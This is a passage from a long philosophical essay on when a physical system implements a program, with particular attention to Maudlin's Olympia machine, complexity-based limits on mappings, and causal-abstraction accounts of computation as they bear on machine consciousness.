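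Requiring separate regions may also exclude too much. Computers with virtual memory move data to wherever there is free space, so a component of the program may have no fixed region. Chalmers suggests treating the machine as running a more complicated program that tracks the data's locations, and then relating that program mathematically to the original.

### Mallah's restrictions on mappings

Mallah, a medical physicist, keeps the counterfactual condition but replaces the requirement of separate regions with limits on information. His main example against Chalmers is a weighing scale with separate spots for weights of 1, 2 and 4 grams. Each weight's presence or absence represents one bit, and the pointer shows the total, from 0 to 7. If we map the pointer positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 to "prime" and the others to "not prime", the pointer would give the correct answer for every combination of weights.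 The spots and the pointer also occupy separate regions, so by Chalmers's conditions, the scale tests whether a number is prime. Yet it only adds up weights, and it works without any astronomical growth.

With more weights, the scale can test larger numbers. We can also decide separately for each spot whether a missing weight means 0 or 1, so an empty scale could "compute" that seventeen is prime, as Mallah notes.

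To exclude the scale, Mallah requires that we can't infer more about the earlier values that produced a component from its physical state than from its own value. When the pointer is at 5, we know that the 4-gram and 1-gram weights are present and the 2-gram weight is missing, whereas the answer "prime" would leave four possibilities open. The scale has therefore preserved its input, and the mapping sorts the inputs into primes and other numbers. The same restriction excludes the strips of paper. The levers pass because from a raised second lever we can infer only that exactly one of the first two levers was up a moment ago, which we can also infer from b1 = 1. A computer may still keep a log of its inputs elsewhere, as long as the mapping doesn't use the log as the answer.

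Mallah also requires that the physical variables behind one component not reveal the present values of the others. Without this rule, we could treat one number as many bits. For example, we could read the eight positions of a dial as three bits, and then say that another part that responds to the dial calculates a complicated function of those bits. We could also read all three bits of the counter from one clock hand. A clock and a dial break both of Mallah's restrictions when we use them to imitate a program with several components, because their positions reveal every present and previous value.

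Mallah prefers this to requiring separate regions, partly because he thinks a definition of computation shouldn't depend on space. In quantum mechanics, a computer could be in a superposition of overlapping positions, and it is implausible that this would stop it from computing. But his restriction on revealing other components would also exclude some reasonable mappings. In a grid of lamps with exactly one lit, for example, the lit lamp's row and column are separate facts, although both depend on the whole grid. Mallah allows them to count as independent because swapping columns leaves the row unchanged, and vice versa. He calls this inheritance, since each component takes over one of the physical system's existing labels. Renumbering a single line of lamps as a grid would not create two independent components. He makes an exception, called transference, when the system's own rules treat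 the line as a grid, as in a program that displays a picture on a rectangular screen.

In a real machine, the exact position of a switch might depend very slightly on earlier inputs, so Mallah's restrictions would seem to disqualify an ordinary computer. He therefore lets us divide the positions into ranges that don't overlap, treat each range as a single value, and check what can be inferred from that value. The weighing scale remains disqualified because the range around 5 still identifies the weights.

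Mallah distinguishes the program a system implements from the run it implements. A run is the sequence of program states the system actually goes through, from its starting state, while implementing the program. Two sets of levers, one starting at 000 and the other at 101, implement the same counter but begin different runs. If programs produce minds, different runs of one program could produce different experiences. A run ends when the program reaches a final state, or when the system leaves the states covered by the mapping and doesn't return, for example because the machine breaks.

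Mallah's restrictions let a steadily advancing clock count as a single bit that switches between 0 and 1. He accepts this because such a bit can't take part in a more complex calculation with other components unless something in the clock actually alternates. By the same reasoning, the clock still runs the eight-label counter, but not the counter with three parts. Mallah tests his restrictions against the known false implementations but does not prove that they rule out all others.

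## Whether machinery that is never used can matter to a mind

Chalmers and Mallah accept a mapping only if the system would also have made the program's other transitions. If this requirement is right and strong AI is true, parts that a system never uses can affect whether it has a mind. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, used an imaginary machine to argue that such parts cannot affect whether a system has conscious experience.

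### Olympia

Maudlin wanted to know how little a machine could do while running a program that produces an experience, such as a toothache. He begins with a machine called Klara, which runs the program in an ordinary way. Klara can be made of silicon, clockwork or anything else, but its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough is a 1 and an empty one is a 0. For a given starting tape, Klara always passes through the same series of internal states and visits the troughs in the same order.

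A second machine, Olympia, reproduces that one run. Maudlin builds it in four steps:

1. Put the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, place another one at the later position and connect the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
2. Send a mechanical arm along the row. Where Klara would have filled a trough, a hose on the arm fills it, and where Klara would have emptied one, the arm knocks open the drain. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain.
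3. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the height the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. On the chosen run, the float is already at the right height, so it stays still.
4. Beside each trough, place a copy of Klara with a wooden block jammed in its gears, frozen in the state that Klara would have reached by that step. A chain connects the block to the float. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over, and another chain stops the arm.

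One more copy of Klara starts if the arm reaches the end of the row. Maudlin defines Olympia as being in a given state of the program if the arm is over a trough where Klara would be in that state, or if an unblocked copy of Klara is in that state.

A program for a toothache would be enormous, but the odd-or-even automaton from the light switch example is small enough to show how the parts fit together. Suppose it starts in state A and reads three troughs that are full, empty and full.

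| Position of the arm | Water on the chosen run | Float | State of Olympia | Standby copy of Klara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trough 1 | full | latched up | A | frozen in A |
| trough 2 | empty | latched down | B | frozen in B |
| trough 3 | full | latched up | B | frozen in B |
| end of the row | none | none | A | frozen in A |

On this run, the arm travels from left to right and the copies do nothing. If someone had filled the second trough beforehand, its float would have risen when the arm released it. The second copy would have started from B, read a 1 and moved to A, as the rules require. Olympia would handle any other tape in the same way, so it meets the counterfactual condition. Without the copies, the arm would make the same movements even if a trough were wrongly filled.

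Maudlin requires each transition to be a real physical change, which rules out easier tricks such as counting a rock's first minute on a table as one state and its second minute as another. He also doesn't rely on the feeling that troughs and hoses are the wrong material for a mind, because he finds it just as baffling that neurons can produce a toothache.

### Why Olympia is a problem

The argument needs five claims:

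1. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period.
2. Connecting or disconnecting the idle copies of Klara does not change Olympia's activity on the chosen run.
3. Olympia runs the program when the copies are connected, and does not run it when they are disconnected.
4. Anything that runs the program on this tape has a toothache.
5. The arm and troughs alone do not have a toothache.

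Claims 3 and 4 imply that Olympia has a toothache when the copies are connected. Claims 1 and 2 then imply that it also has one when they are disconnected, which contradicts claim 5. Maudlin thinks the claim to reject is claim 4, the strong AI hypothesis.

Claim 1, the activity principle, is Maudlin's "supervenience thesis". He supports it by noting that experiences happen at definite times, that stimulating part of a brain produces a pain or a visual experience at that moment, and that brain recordings change with the type of mental activity. This is good evidence that an experience depends on what the brain is like at the time, but weaker evidence that only activity matters, because stimulating a brain always changes its activity and none of these experiments alters only an unused connection.

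Someone might object to claim 2 that a change in what would have happened is itself a change in physical activity. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball still takes the same path for the same physical reasons, although a ball launched differently would now take a different path than it would have before.

He also offers smaller changes to Olympia, in case removing so much clockwork seems bound to disturb something. We could hang a thin strip of metal between the frozen gears of each copy without touching them. The gears would then jam if the block came out, so Olympia would no longer run the program. Or the chains could slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled them. The toothache would have to disappear once the chains became too weak, although nothing in the machine moved any differently.

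The same problem arises for brains. Suppose two recordings show the same neurons firing at the same times, but between the recordings someone cut a connection that played no part in either. According to Maudlin, a supporter of the computational theory has to allow that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second. The supporter could reply that one cut leaves a slightly different program that is also enough for a mind, but this reply becomes harder to maintain as more connections are cut.

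### Deleting one transition at a time

Bishop makes the cuts one after another, adapting Chalmers's argument about replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips that respond in exactly the same way. Chalmers thought it absurd that the person's experience could fade during the replacement while they still sincerely believed it was vivid, so he concluded that the experience wouldn't fade.

Bishop's robot, R1, runs a program of the kind Chalmers thinks would produce experience. It looks at a red square and repeatedly reports the colour. Since the input never changes, the robot follows only one path through the program. At each point where the path could branch, Bishop deletes a transition that the robot doesn't take. After enough deletions, only a single line of states remains, like the movements of a clockwork toy, but the robot has reported red throughout.

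If the counterfactual condition decides which robots have experiences, the experience of red must fade or stop somewhere in the series. Yet each robot differs from the one before only in lacking a transition that neither would have used. Bishop finds it incredible that such a deletion could change the experience, and concludes that the first and last robots have the same one. He then argues that a rock would have it too, because Putnam's method can match a rock to any single line of states. The deletions don't establish this last step, because the last robot still has circuits in which each state produces the next, and someone could think that those circuits matter even though the deleted transitions didn't.

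Chalmers objected that the last robot, unlike the first, is insensitive to its input. Bishop replied by imagining a camera fault that leaves the image of a red square permanently in R1's visual memory, whatever is in front of the robot. R1 can no longer respond to the scene, but its program is intact and reads the same data as before, so Bishop sees no reason for its experience to change.

Chalmers answered that the sensitivity that matters is inside the system. If some of a blind person's thoughts were different, they would still affect the others differently, but a humanoid programmed to go through one fixed series of brain states has no such flexibility. He considers the blind person conscious and the humanoid not. Each deletion removes part of the causal organisation that Chalmers thinks a mind depends on. He also says that the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. His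 argument about neurons relied on the beliefs staying the same, so it would not apply to the robot.

This reply is consistent, but it implies that a robot could lose its beliefs while every signal in its circuits and every word of its reports stayed the same. Maudlin had already objected to a similar idea. Some people would say that Olympia threatens only theories of consciousness, since understanding depends more on what a system can do. Against this view, Maudlin imagines a version of Olympia that produces a sentence. It would mean what it said while the metal strips were out of the way, but would mean nothing if they were moved a few centimetres, even though it would produce the same sentence by the same movements.

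### Replaying a brain

We can also remove the causal links between a system's parts. Suppose an electronic brain, B1, has a vivid experience while engineers log every change in each of its artificial neurons. They then build B2 with the same neurons in the same arrangement, but each neuron ignores its inputs and replays its own part of the log. The neurons in B2 fire exactly when those in B1 did.

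Maudlin discusses an earlier case by Arnold Zuboff, in which small devices trigger each of a brain's neurons at the right moment, even when the neurons are scattered across the universe. He thinks supporters of the computational theory can easily deny that the scattered neurons have an experience. In the original brain, one neuron's firing makes another fire, but each scattered neuron would fire whatever the others did, so they aren't running the program. The same answer applies to B2, and it is compatible with the activity principle because passing signals between neurons is part of a brain's activity.

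The difficulty returns if we give B2 standby machinery like Olympia's. Suppose a monitor on each neuron would hand control to an idle copy of B1 if anything departed from the log. Suppose also that we prune B1 as Bishop pruned his robot, by deleting every response it doesn't use. We now have four brains whose neurons fire in the same pattern.

| Brain | Do the neurons make one another fire? | Would it respond correctly if something were different? |
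|---|---|---|
| B1 | yes | yes |
| pruned B1 | yes | no |
| B2 | no | no |
| B2 with standby copies | no | yes |

The activity principle implies that pruning B1 does not change its experience. It also implies that B2 has the same experience with or without the standby copies, apart from any effect of the monitors, which hardly seem important. If meeting the counterfactual condition is enough for running a program, then strong AI implies that B1 and B2 with standby copies have the same experience, because both run the same program in the same way. Together, these claims imply that all four brains have the experience, including B2 without standby copies.

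A supporter of strong AI can accept this result, because the hypothesis allows for minds that don't come from running the right program. In Olympia's case, this means rejecting claim 5, which Maudlin bases on the further requirement that a conscious system must perform some nontrivial computation. But then the counterfactual condition no longer rules out minds in simple objects. An arm that moves steadily along a row is little more than a clock, so a clock could feel pain.

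### Denying that standby machinery counts

Most people would rather say that B2 with standby copies doesn't run the program. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia doesn't compute either, because a system computes only if its input actively causes what it does, and the water in Olympia's troughs doesn't guide the arm on the chosen run. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* also defends computational theories, arguing that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations.

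Mallah's restrictions seem to exclude Olympia for the same reason that they exclude the weighing scale. In the small example, Olympia is in B when the arm is over the third trough. From B alone, we can't tell whether the machine was previously in A and read a 1 or was in B and read a 0. From the arm's position, we can tell that the machine was in B and read a 0, so the physical state preserves more of the history than the program state does.

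Requiring the input to be an active cause is reasonable even apart from questions about minds, and it prevents the argument from reaching B2. But pruning B1 leaves all its active causes in place, so anyone who also accepts the activity principle must conclude that the pruned brain has B1's experience, even though it could never have done anything else. Bishop would then be right that the deleted transitions didn't matter, even if he is wrong about rocks.

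The philosopher Colin Klein holds that the activity of computing consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of a system's material, so a system can run a program on some inputs without having the structure to handle all of them. This view requires changing what "the right program" means, because two systems with different complete programs could have the same experience as long as the parts they used were the same.

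In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) keep more of the counterfactual condition. They still require a system to have the right responses to changes that never happen, but each response must belong to a part that is at work during the actual run, so an idle backup doesn't count. Their example is a memory register that the system reads and writes at every step. We can ask what would have happened if the register had held a different value, but it also helps produce the system's actual state. Kanai and Ma mistakenly call Olympia's arm the idle component, when the arm does the moving and the copies of Klara are idle. Their condition still excludes Olympia, because only the copies could provide the other responses.

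The pruned brain is a harder case for Kanai and Ma. Suppose one of its neurons has lost only some molecules that would have let it respond to a signal it never received. If the whole neuron is one part, that part was active during the run, so the lost response matters and the activity principle is false. If those molecules are a separate part, they were idle and their loss makes no difference. The answer therefore depends on how the brain is divided into parts. Kanai and Ma require the system's own causal behaviour to determine that division, so their reply to Maudlin works only if it actually does.

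### Denying that only activity matters

The other option is to reject the activity principle. A cut connection is a physical fact about a brain now, even if no signal was going to cross it, and so is the weakness of a rusty chain. Experience might depend on a system's whole present state, including its dispositions (how its parts are ready to respond). Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, already counts inactive elements. They also suggest that a zero inside an AI model carries information, as does an artificial neuron that doesn't fire. But these examples are less strange than Olympia, because the model uses the zero in its next calculation, while nothing on the chosen run uses the copies of Klara.

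Chalmers takes this option. He admits that it may be hard to see how a mere disposition could affect experience, but says the same is true of any physical property. He believes that the physical world and consciousness could have been connected differently, so he has no special difficulty with a connection that involves dispositions. This shows that the view is possible but doesn't explain why it would be true. Campero and colleagues cite Fekete and Edelman, who object that anyone who makes experience depend on what might have happened must explain how it does so.

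Anyone who rejects the activity principle must also accept that the strip of metal between Olympia's gears could end a toothache without touching anything. Campero and colleagues report Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking neurons that would otherwise have been active. If unused dispositions matter too, a drug that disabled only neurons that were going to stay silent might also end an experience. The patient couldn't report the change, because a different report would require different neural activity. They would later remember the experience as uninterrupted.

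## Excluding or discounting mappings by their complexity

Another way to exclude the rock is to look at the mapping instead of the machinery. The mapping from a laptop's circuits to its program is simple, and we can apply it without running the program ourselves. Putnam's mapping for a rock is a list that nobody could write without running the program, so on this view all the computing happens in producing the list, and the rock runs nothing.

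One commenter on *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objected that a mapping is inert. The man in the Chinese room follows the rulebook, but a mapping for a bag of popcorn doesn't move the popcorn, and it exists in principle even if nobody writes it down. If a program ran only once somebody had produced a mapping, your brain would have no mind until somebody mapped it. The author replied that the computation happened earlier, when somebody built the mapping, much as a typist's thinking happens in the brain a few milliseconds before the fingers move.

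That reply doesn't cover mappings that nobody has built. A better answer requires only that a simple mapping exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Presumably one exists for a brain and not for a rock, but this depends on what "simple" means.

### Length and work

One measure of a mapping is its length, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that turns a description of the object into the right labels. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity or algorithmic complexity. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a string of a million 1s, which is long but takes only slightly more bits to specify than the number 1,000,000. The article also distinguishes this measure from computational complexity, the time and memory a computation needs. A length test would exclude mappings that take too many bits to write down, while a work test would exclude those that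 take too much computation to apply.

A length test alone doesn't stop a clock from counting as running a program. A mapping can take only the time t from the clock, run the program for t steps, and use the resulting state as the label. This mapping contains the program, its starting state and a line or two of instructions, and it gets no longer however long the clock runs. If the program is short, so is the mapping, even for a run of a trillion steps.

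A work test alone has the opposite weakness. It would not exclude Putnam's list for the rock, because once somebody has written the list out, finding any label on it takes a single look-up, even though the list is enormous.

| Mapping | Length | Work to find the label for step t |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's list for a rock | grows with every step | one look-up |
| "read the time, run the program" | fixed, slightly longer than the program | t steps of the program |
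| reading a laptop's memory | fixed and short | one pass through the memory |

Only the laptop's mapping does well in both columns, so a plausible rule needs both tests.

The clock example also shows why the LessWrong post is wrong to claim that matching integers to arbitrary Turing machines would require solving the halting problem. No general method can decide in advance whether any given program will ever stop, which is what solving that problem would take. But to label the number 500, we only have to run the machine for 500 steps, and if it stops sooner, we can repeat its last state.

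### Aaronson's waterfall

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a work test using a waterfall. Over a fixed period, the laws of physics take each possible starting state of the waterfall to a different final state. Suppose we want the waterfall to compute the function that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1. We pick three starting states and label them 1, 2 and 3, then label their final states 2, 3 and 1, respectively. With enough states, we could label the starting states as chess positions and the final states as codes for good moves. Unlike Putnam's mapping for the rock, this labelling covers every input, not just one run.

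Aaronson asks whether the waterfall would help anybody play chess. To use it, we'd need an efficient way to turn a chess position into a starting state and an efficient way to read a good move from the final state. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use it and needs about the same time and memory. If he is right, the translation would itself involve working out the move. With a chess computer, the translation only requires pressing keys and reading a screen. Aaronson has not proved the conjecture, and he says that the details depend on the physics of waterfalls.

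Someone could cheat by describing the final states in a way that already includes the best moves. Aaronson replies that every computational problem assumes a reasonable way of writing its inputs and outputs. For example, factoring a number would be trivial if the number were written as a list of its prime factors. This is a fair answer for chess, but it leaves "reasonable" undefined, and a supporter of strong AI needs a definition that doesn't depend on anybody's purposes.

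Complexity theorists often compare two problems by asking whether a fast program could solve one with help from a device that solves the other. If the program can already solve the first problem alone, the answer is always yes, because it can ignore the device. So for easy problems, theorists restrict the program, for example to a very small memory. Aaronson concludes that "this waterfall plays chess" is an empty claim unless whatever translates the waterfall's states into chess moves is too weak to play chess itself. The same rule for minds would allow a mapping only if whatever applies it is too weak to run the mind by itself.

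The rule is harder to apply to minds because chess is a large family of questions, whereas a toothache may be a single run of a program. One reader of the LessWrong post noted that if we consider only a few inputs, it is hard to rule out any account of what an object is computing. With one known run, the translator can contain the answers unless its length is limited. The waterfall test also depends on what the water would do from starting states it is never in. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin and Bishop that unused possibilities can't affect experience will doubt that usefulness for chess, or for anything else, can determine whether a mind exists.

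### The dispute between Almond and Barta

*Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009) recommended the essays of Paul Almond, a former programmer and computing teacher, to LessWrong readers. One essay is about what it means for a physical system to implement a mind. Silas Barta objected to that essay in the comments, and Almond joined the discussion.

Barta called the mapping an interpreter. He argued that to keep finding WordStar in a wall's random molecular motion, you must keep adding to the interpreter, so you are the algorithm and the wall is background noise. A PC's interpreter, which he took to include the screen, keyboard and mouse, stays the same size. Almond answered that a fixed interpreter is enough if we only want to say that a computation ran for ten seconds. He added that the object need not be random. A clock's interpreter, for example, never has to grow.

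steven0461 thought that complexity comes in degrees and asked how much of it could be in the interpreter before the object stopped running the program. Barta suggested asking whether the interpreter is longer than the program it finds. This would exclude the clock, though only by a line or two of instructions.

Almond replied with the example of a mind whose program is 10^21 bits long. On Barta's rule, this mind could be conscious if an interpreter of 10^21 bits could find it, but would not exist if the interpreter needed one more bit. Barta answered that anyone who needs 10^21 + 1 bits to extract a 10^21-bit program they already know should conclude that they wrote a program one bit too long. He compared the supposed mind to a computer sold on condition that the buyer checks every answer by hand. Almond agreed that he would want a refund, but said he would also want one if the interpreter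 were one bit shorter than the program, or even much shorter.

Almond seems right that nothing special happens when the two lengths are equal. Length can still matter, just as hills differ from mountains even though no exact height separates them. But a vague boundary is harder to accept for minds than for mountains, because it is difficult to imagine a borderline case of having a mind.

Barta accepted borderline cases, proposing that an object partly implements a program if you can learn something about the program's results by learning about the object. A clock fails this test because you can learn from it only how many steps to run. But even an inert printed record of everything the program did would pass easily.

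### A mind that encrypts itself

Almond pointed out that he would also need an algorithm to find the program in Barta's brain, and asked whether this meant that Barta was "not all there". He then imagined a mind, running in a virtual world, that encrypts itself in an endless series of small steps, each making the mind slightly harder to detect. Almond asked when the mind would stop existing or, if it came to exist only partially, what that would be like for the mind.

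Encryption combines data with a key. For example, if four bits of the mind's state are 0110 and the key is 1101, combining each pair of bits with xor gives 1011. Applying the key to 1011 in the same way gives back 0110. Real encryption is more complicated, but it also lets anyone with a short key recover the data quickly. The encrypted mind can therefore pass both tests, because there is a short mapping that is easy to apply. Finding that mapping without the key is hard.

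The same arithmetic can match a mind to a sandstorm. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* gives roughly this example in a comment by its writer. If four bits describing the sand are 1011, the key 1101 turns them into the mind's 0110. But this key is as long as the mind's whole state, and we need a new one at every moment because the sand doesn't follow the program. A 256-bit key used throughout has only 2^256 possible values, so there is almost no chance that any of them would turn the sand into a long and coherent life. The length test therefore separates the encrypted mind from the sandstorm, which is a strong point in the test's favour.

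If we also count the work of finding the mapping, whether a mind exists may depend on who is looking. A reader called loqi raised this in the 2009 discussion by asking what would happen if the mind shared its key with a few others.

A later post, *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, uses a thought experiment by Aaronson to argue that the location of the decryption key shouldn't affect whether an encrypted mind is conscious. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Suppose a company runs emulated brains as workers under this encryption and decrypts only their finished work. According to the post, encryption is unlikely to remove the workers' experience while the key is nearby. We then move the key away a centimetre at a time until it is a light year away, and finally destroy it. Neither a single movement nor the destruction of something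 so distant seems able to end the workers' experience, so the post concludes that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no key exists.

This is a good reason not to count the work of finding a mapping. But the argument assumes that digital minds can be conscious, and that they remain conscious when encrypted with the key at hand. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) starts from a simplified version of the same technique and reaches the opposite conclusion, that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular person.

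### Weights instead of a cutoff

Almond's own answer is that the self-encrypting mind never stops existing, but its measure falls. For him, a mind has less measure when a smaller proportion of all possible algorithms for searching a physical system would find something like it. He sets no minimum measure for existence, because he accepts that every interpretation produces a real object.

Such a discount might give a mapping of L bits a weight of 2^-L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A mapping of 100 bits would then have 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of a mapping of 110 bits. A mapping from a real brain would be far longer than either. Under this formula, the extra bit in Almond's example halves the mind's weight instead of reducing it to zero, but 1,000 extra bits would divide the weight by about 10^301.

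Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, came to a similar idea before he read the details of Almond's essay. He asked how much moral importance to give a physical system when we can interpret it as running many programs. He gives each interpretation a weight, with the weights for one system adding up to 1. He then multiplies the moral value of each computation by its weight and adds the results.

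To weight interpretations by their simplicity, Tomasik suggests a formula like 2^-L. He also gives more weight to interpretations that are reliable, meaning that the system would have made the same transitions in slightly different surroundings, and to those that are counterfactually robust, meaning that it would also have followed the program's other branches. In his example, a program has Santa Claus come to New York if there is wind in London, and the Earth go round the Sun if there isn't. On a windless day, the world does what the program requires, but this interpretation gets a low weight because Santa would not have come if the wind had blown. Chalmers would reject such an interpretation. Tomasik is less strict because he shares Bishop's doubt that deleting an unused transition could change an experience. On Tomasik's approach, reconnecting Olympia's idle copies of Klara would increase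 the weight of a toothache that already had some weight.

If we label everything before noon as one state and everything after noon as another, any object runs a program that moves from the first state to the second and stops. This mapping is short, reliable and robust, so the scheme awkwardly gives it a high weight. Tomasik considers whether such tiny computations matter so little that their weight is harmless, or whether they matter more in total than human minds do because there are so many of them.

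Clocks are again a problem, because a weight based on length is the same for the mapping "read the time, run the program" whether the run lasts ten steps or a trillion. We could also divide the weight by the number of steps needed to apply the mapping, but a trillion steps would reduce it only as much as adding about 40 bits to the mapping's length. A program with long code would already have a tiny weight because its mapping is long, but a short program that takes a long time to produce anything interesting would keep much more of its weight in every clock.

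Tomasik also tried treating the weights as probabilities. Each computation's weight would be the probability that it explains everything the system does, taking its simplicity into account. Scientists judge theories this way, but he realised that it would probably give the same result. Given enough data, the best explanation of a brain's physical behaviour is the laws of physics rather than the program for a mind.

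### The choice of language

The length of a mapping depends on the language we write it in. Suppose a machine receives 0001 and 0001 and produces 0010. If we read the digits in the usual way, it has added 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read them from right to left, it has turned 8 and 8 into 4, and if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it has turned 14 and 14 into 13. The first reading seems simplest, but the second would be shorter to describe in a language where right to left is the default order for numbers.

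An early proposal by Mallah, the Simplest Mapping Algorithm, was to locate the parts of a computation with the simplest program that could find them, even if they moved around inside the system. Finney objected that Kolmogorov complexity is not uniquely defined, so different languages could select different programs.

One general-purpose language can imitate another by means of a translation program, so the lengths of a mapping in the two languages differ by no more than the length of the longer translator. If the translators take 10,000 bits, a mapping that is a billion bits too long will still be too long after a change of language, but the change could easily reverse the order of two mappings of 100 and 110 bits. The choice of language therefore matters little for excluding a wall that supposedly runs WordStar, but a great deal for comparing the measures of two minds that are both fairly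 easy to find.

Almond hoped to find a language with as little built-in bias as possible by testing languages against each other, without relying on a third language, any hardware or any physics. Readers of steven0461's post were not convinced. One argued that Almond really wanted a language in which complicated things have complicated descriptions, which would replace one bias with another. Nobody in the discussion settled which language should be used to determine a mind's measure.

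### What less measure means for a mind

Almond said that a fall in measure would not change how a mind feels, but would affect how likely you are to be in a given situation. If you could exist in either of two situations, and one had a thousandth of the other's measure, you should think you are more likely to be in the one with more measure. He defended this with a case in which two simulated people are about to see balls of different colours.

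When Almond said that there are more ways to find a mind with more measure, loqi asked, "More ways for who to find you?" Almond's definition refers to all possible search algorithms, so he doesn't need to name an observer. But he still has to explain why the number of ways to find a mind should affect what that mind expects to see.

If less measure doesn't mean less feeling, a rock that contains every possible pain contains each of them at full strength, however small its measure. Someone who is unsure where they are can use the weights only to conclude that they probably aren't in the rock, and a mind that already knew it was there would have no use for them. Tomasik's weights have a clearer purpose. He doesn't think there is an objective fact about which systems are conscious, so he can use the weights to decide how much to care about a system. People who think there is an objective fact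 about whether a mind exists can't use the weights in that way, and still need to know whether the rock is in pain.

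## Requiring computational structure that belongs to the system itself

Chalmers, Mallah and Almond all try to distinguish the right mappings from the wrong ones. In his 1990 address, Searle argued that this kind of work could not rescue the computational view of the mind. In his view, somebody assigns even the best mapping from a laptop to its program, so nothing about the laptop itself makes it a computer.

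### Why Searle thought a tighter definition would not help

Searle wrote that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics." If you open a home computer, you will find voltages but no 0s or 1s. He cited the philosopher Ned Block, who described electrical gates that use 4 volts for one digit and 7 volts for the other, and said that this assignment is only a convention. Block also described gates that work by having a cat strain at its leash to reach cheese. Searle concluded that the cat and the chip count as the same computer only because we interpret both in the same way.

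Searle compared computation with a heart pumping blood and a leaf photosynthesising, which happen whether or not anybody describes them that way. He asked whether brains compute in that sense and decided that they couldn't, because computing depends on an outside interpretation. In his view, adding causal conditions to the definition would mean that a wall no longer counts as running WordStar, but whether a physical system computes would still depend on interpretation.

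*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes this claim from the one behind the Chinese room. In the Chinese room argument, Searle accepts that a machine has symbols but denies that they are enough for meaning. He later argued that a machine's states become symbols only when somebody treats them as symbols. If he is right, strong AI implies that your mind depends on somebody interpreting your brain, and that interpreter would already need a mind.

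Searle's argument is weakest where it infers that computation depends on an observer because it is not a physical feature like mass. Physics has no term for pumps either, yet Searle agrees that hearts really are pumps. He argues that computers are different because we define a pump by its physical effects and a computer by the symbols we assign to it. An adequate reply therefore has to define computing without mentioning assigned symbols.

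### Representation and function

Jerry Fodor's slogan for the semantic accounts was "no computation without representation". On these accounts, a rock computes nothing, however well its states map onto a program's, because those states don't represent anything.

But if a state represents something only because people use it that way, as with the digits on a pocket calculator, then Searle's objection still applies to the account. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for representation that don't mention users. The state must carry information about some property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A thermostat meets all three. Its metal strip bends with the room's temperature, the thermostat uses the bend to switch the heating, and a candle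 held near the strip would make it misrepresent a cold room as warm.

These conditions are harder to apply to the intermediate steps of a calculation. Suppose a child is comparing two drawings of faces, and we want to know whether some state in her brain represents "same expression". That depends on what the state does in the procedure her brain is carrying out, so we have to know which program is running before we can say what the state represents. Geiger and colleagues accept this order of explanation and warn that loose rules for mappings would produce too many representations as well as too many programs. A semantic account that uses representation to choose between programs therefore needs another source of meaning, such as the system's history or its contact with the world. A program running in isolation, which Finney's definition of strong AI includes, might then not count as running.

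*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) describes Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, which defines a computer without reference to meaning, as a mechanism with the function of processing states according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between states that many materials could supply. In Block's electrical gates, all voltages close to 4 volts have the same effect on the next gate, and all voltages close to 7 volts have a different effect. People choose which group to call "1", and that choice affects whether we say a gate computes AND or OR, but they don't choose which voltages have the same effect. By contrast, nothing in Putnam's rock responds to s1 and s3 in the same way.

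This requirement excludes rocks, walls and pails of water, which have no parts whose function is to process anything. It also excludes stomachs, because digestion depends on particular chemicals. But "function" suggests a purpose. A laptop presumably gets its function from its designers and users, and a brain from evolution. If a function requires such a history, an exact copy of your brain that formed by chance would run no program, even though its neurons fired just as yours do. We could avoid this by defining a part's function as whatever it contributes to the system now, but we would then have to say exactly which contributions count.

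### Testing a program by intervening

The theory of causal abstraction gives such an account. A program describes a system if changing the system's parts has the effects that the program predicts. One of the examples that Geiger and colleagues use takes four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and has three rules:

- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and otherwise 0
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and otherwise 0
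- C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal, and otherwise 0

With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the program sets B1 to 1 and B2 to 0, so its answer C is 0. Psychologists give children and chimpanzees a picture version of this task, asking whether two pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched.

Suppose somebody claims that a chip runs this program and that one part of the chip holds B2. We can leave the inputs alone and force that part into the state that stands for 1. If the claim is true, the answer will change to 1, so if it doesn't, the claim is false. In general, if we intervene on the system and translate the result, we must get what the program would have produced under the corresponding intervention. Formally, τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is a causal model of the physical system, H is the program, i is an intervention on the system, ω translates interventions and τ translates states.

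This is a more exact version of the counterfactual condition, and engineers can test it directly on artificial neural networks because they can read and change every number inside them. It isn't defined in terms of users or purposes. It also partly answers Searle, because interpreting a chip a certain way can't make its output change when we force one of its parts into a new state.

We still have to decide what may count as a part. The strictest version requires each variable in the program to have its own group of neurons. Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the pairs task and could not find the program in that form. They found it after rotating the space of neuron values so that each new variable was a weighted sum of the values of several neurons. They therefore define implementation relative to a set of permitted translations, which we apply before looking for the parts.

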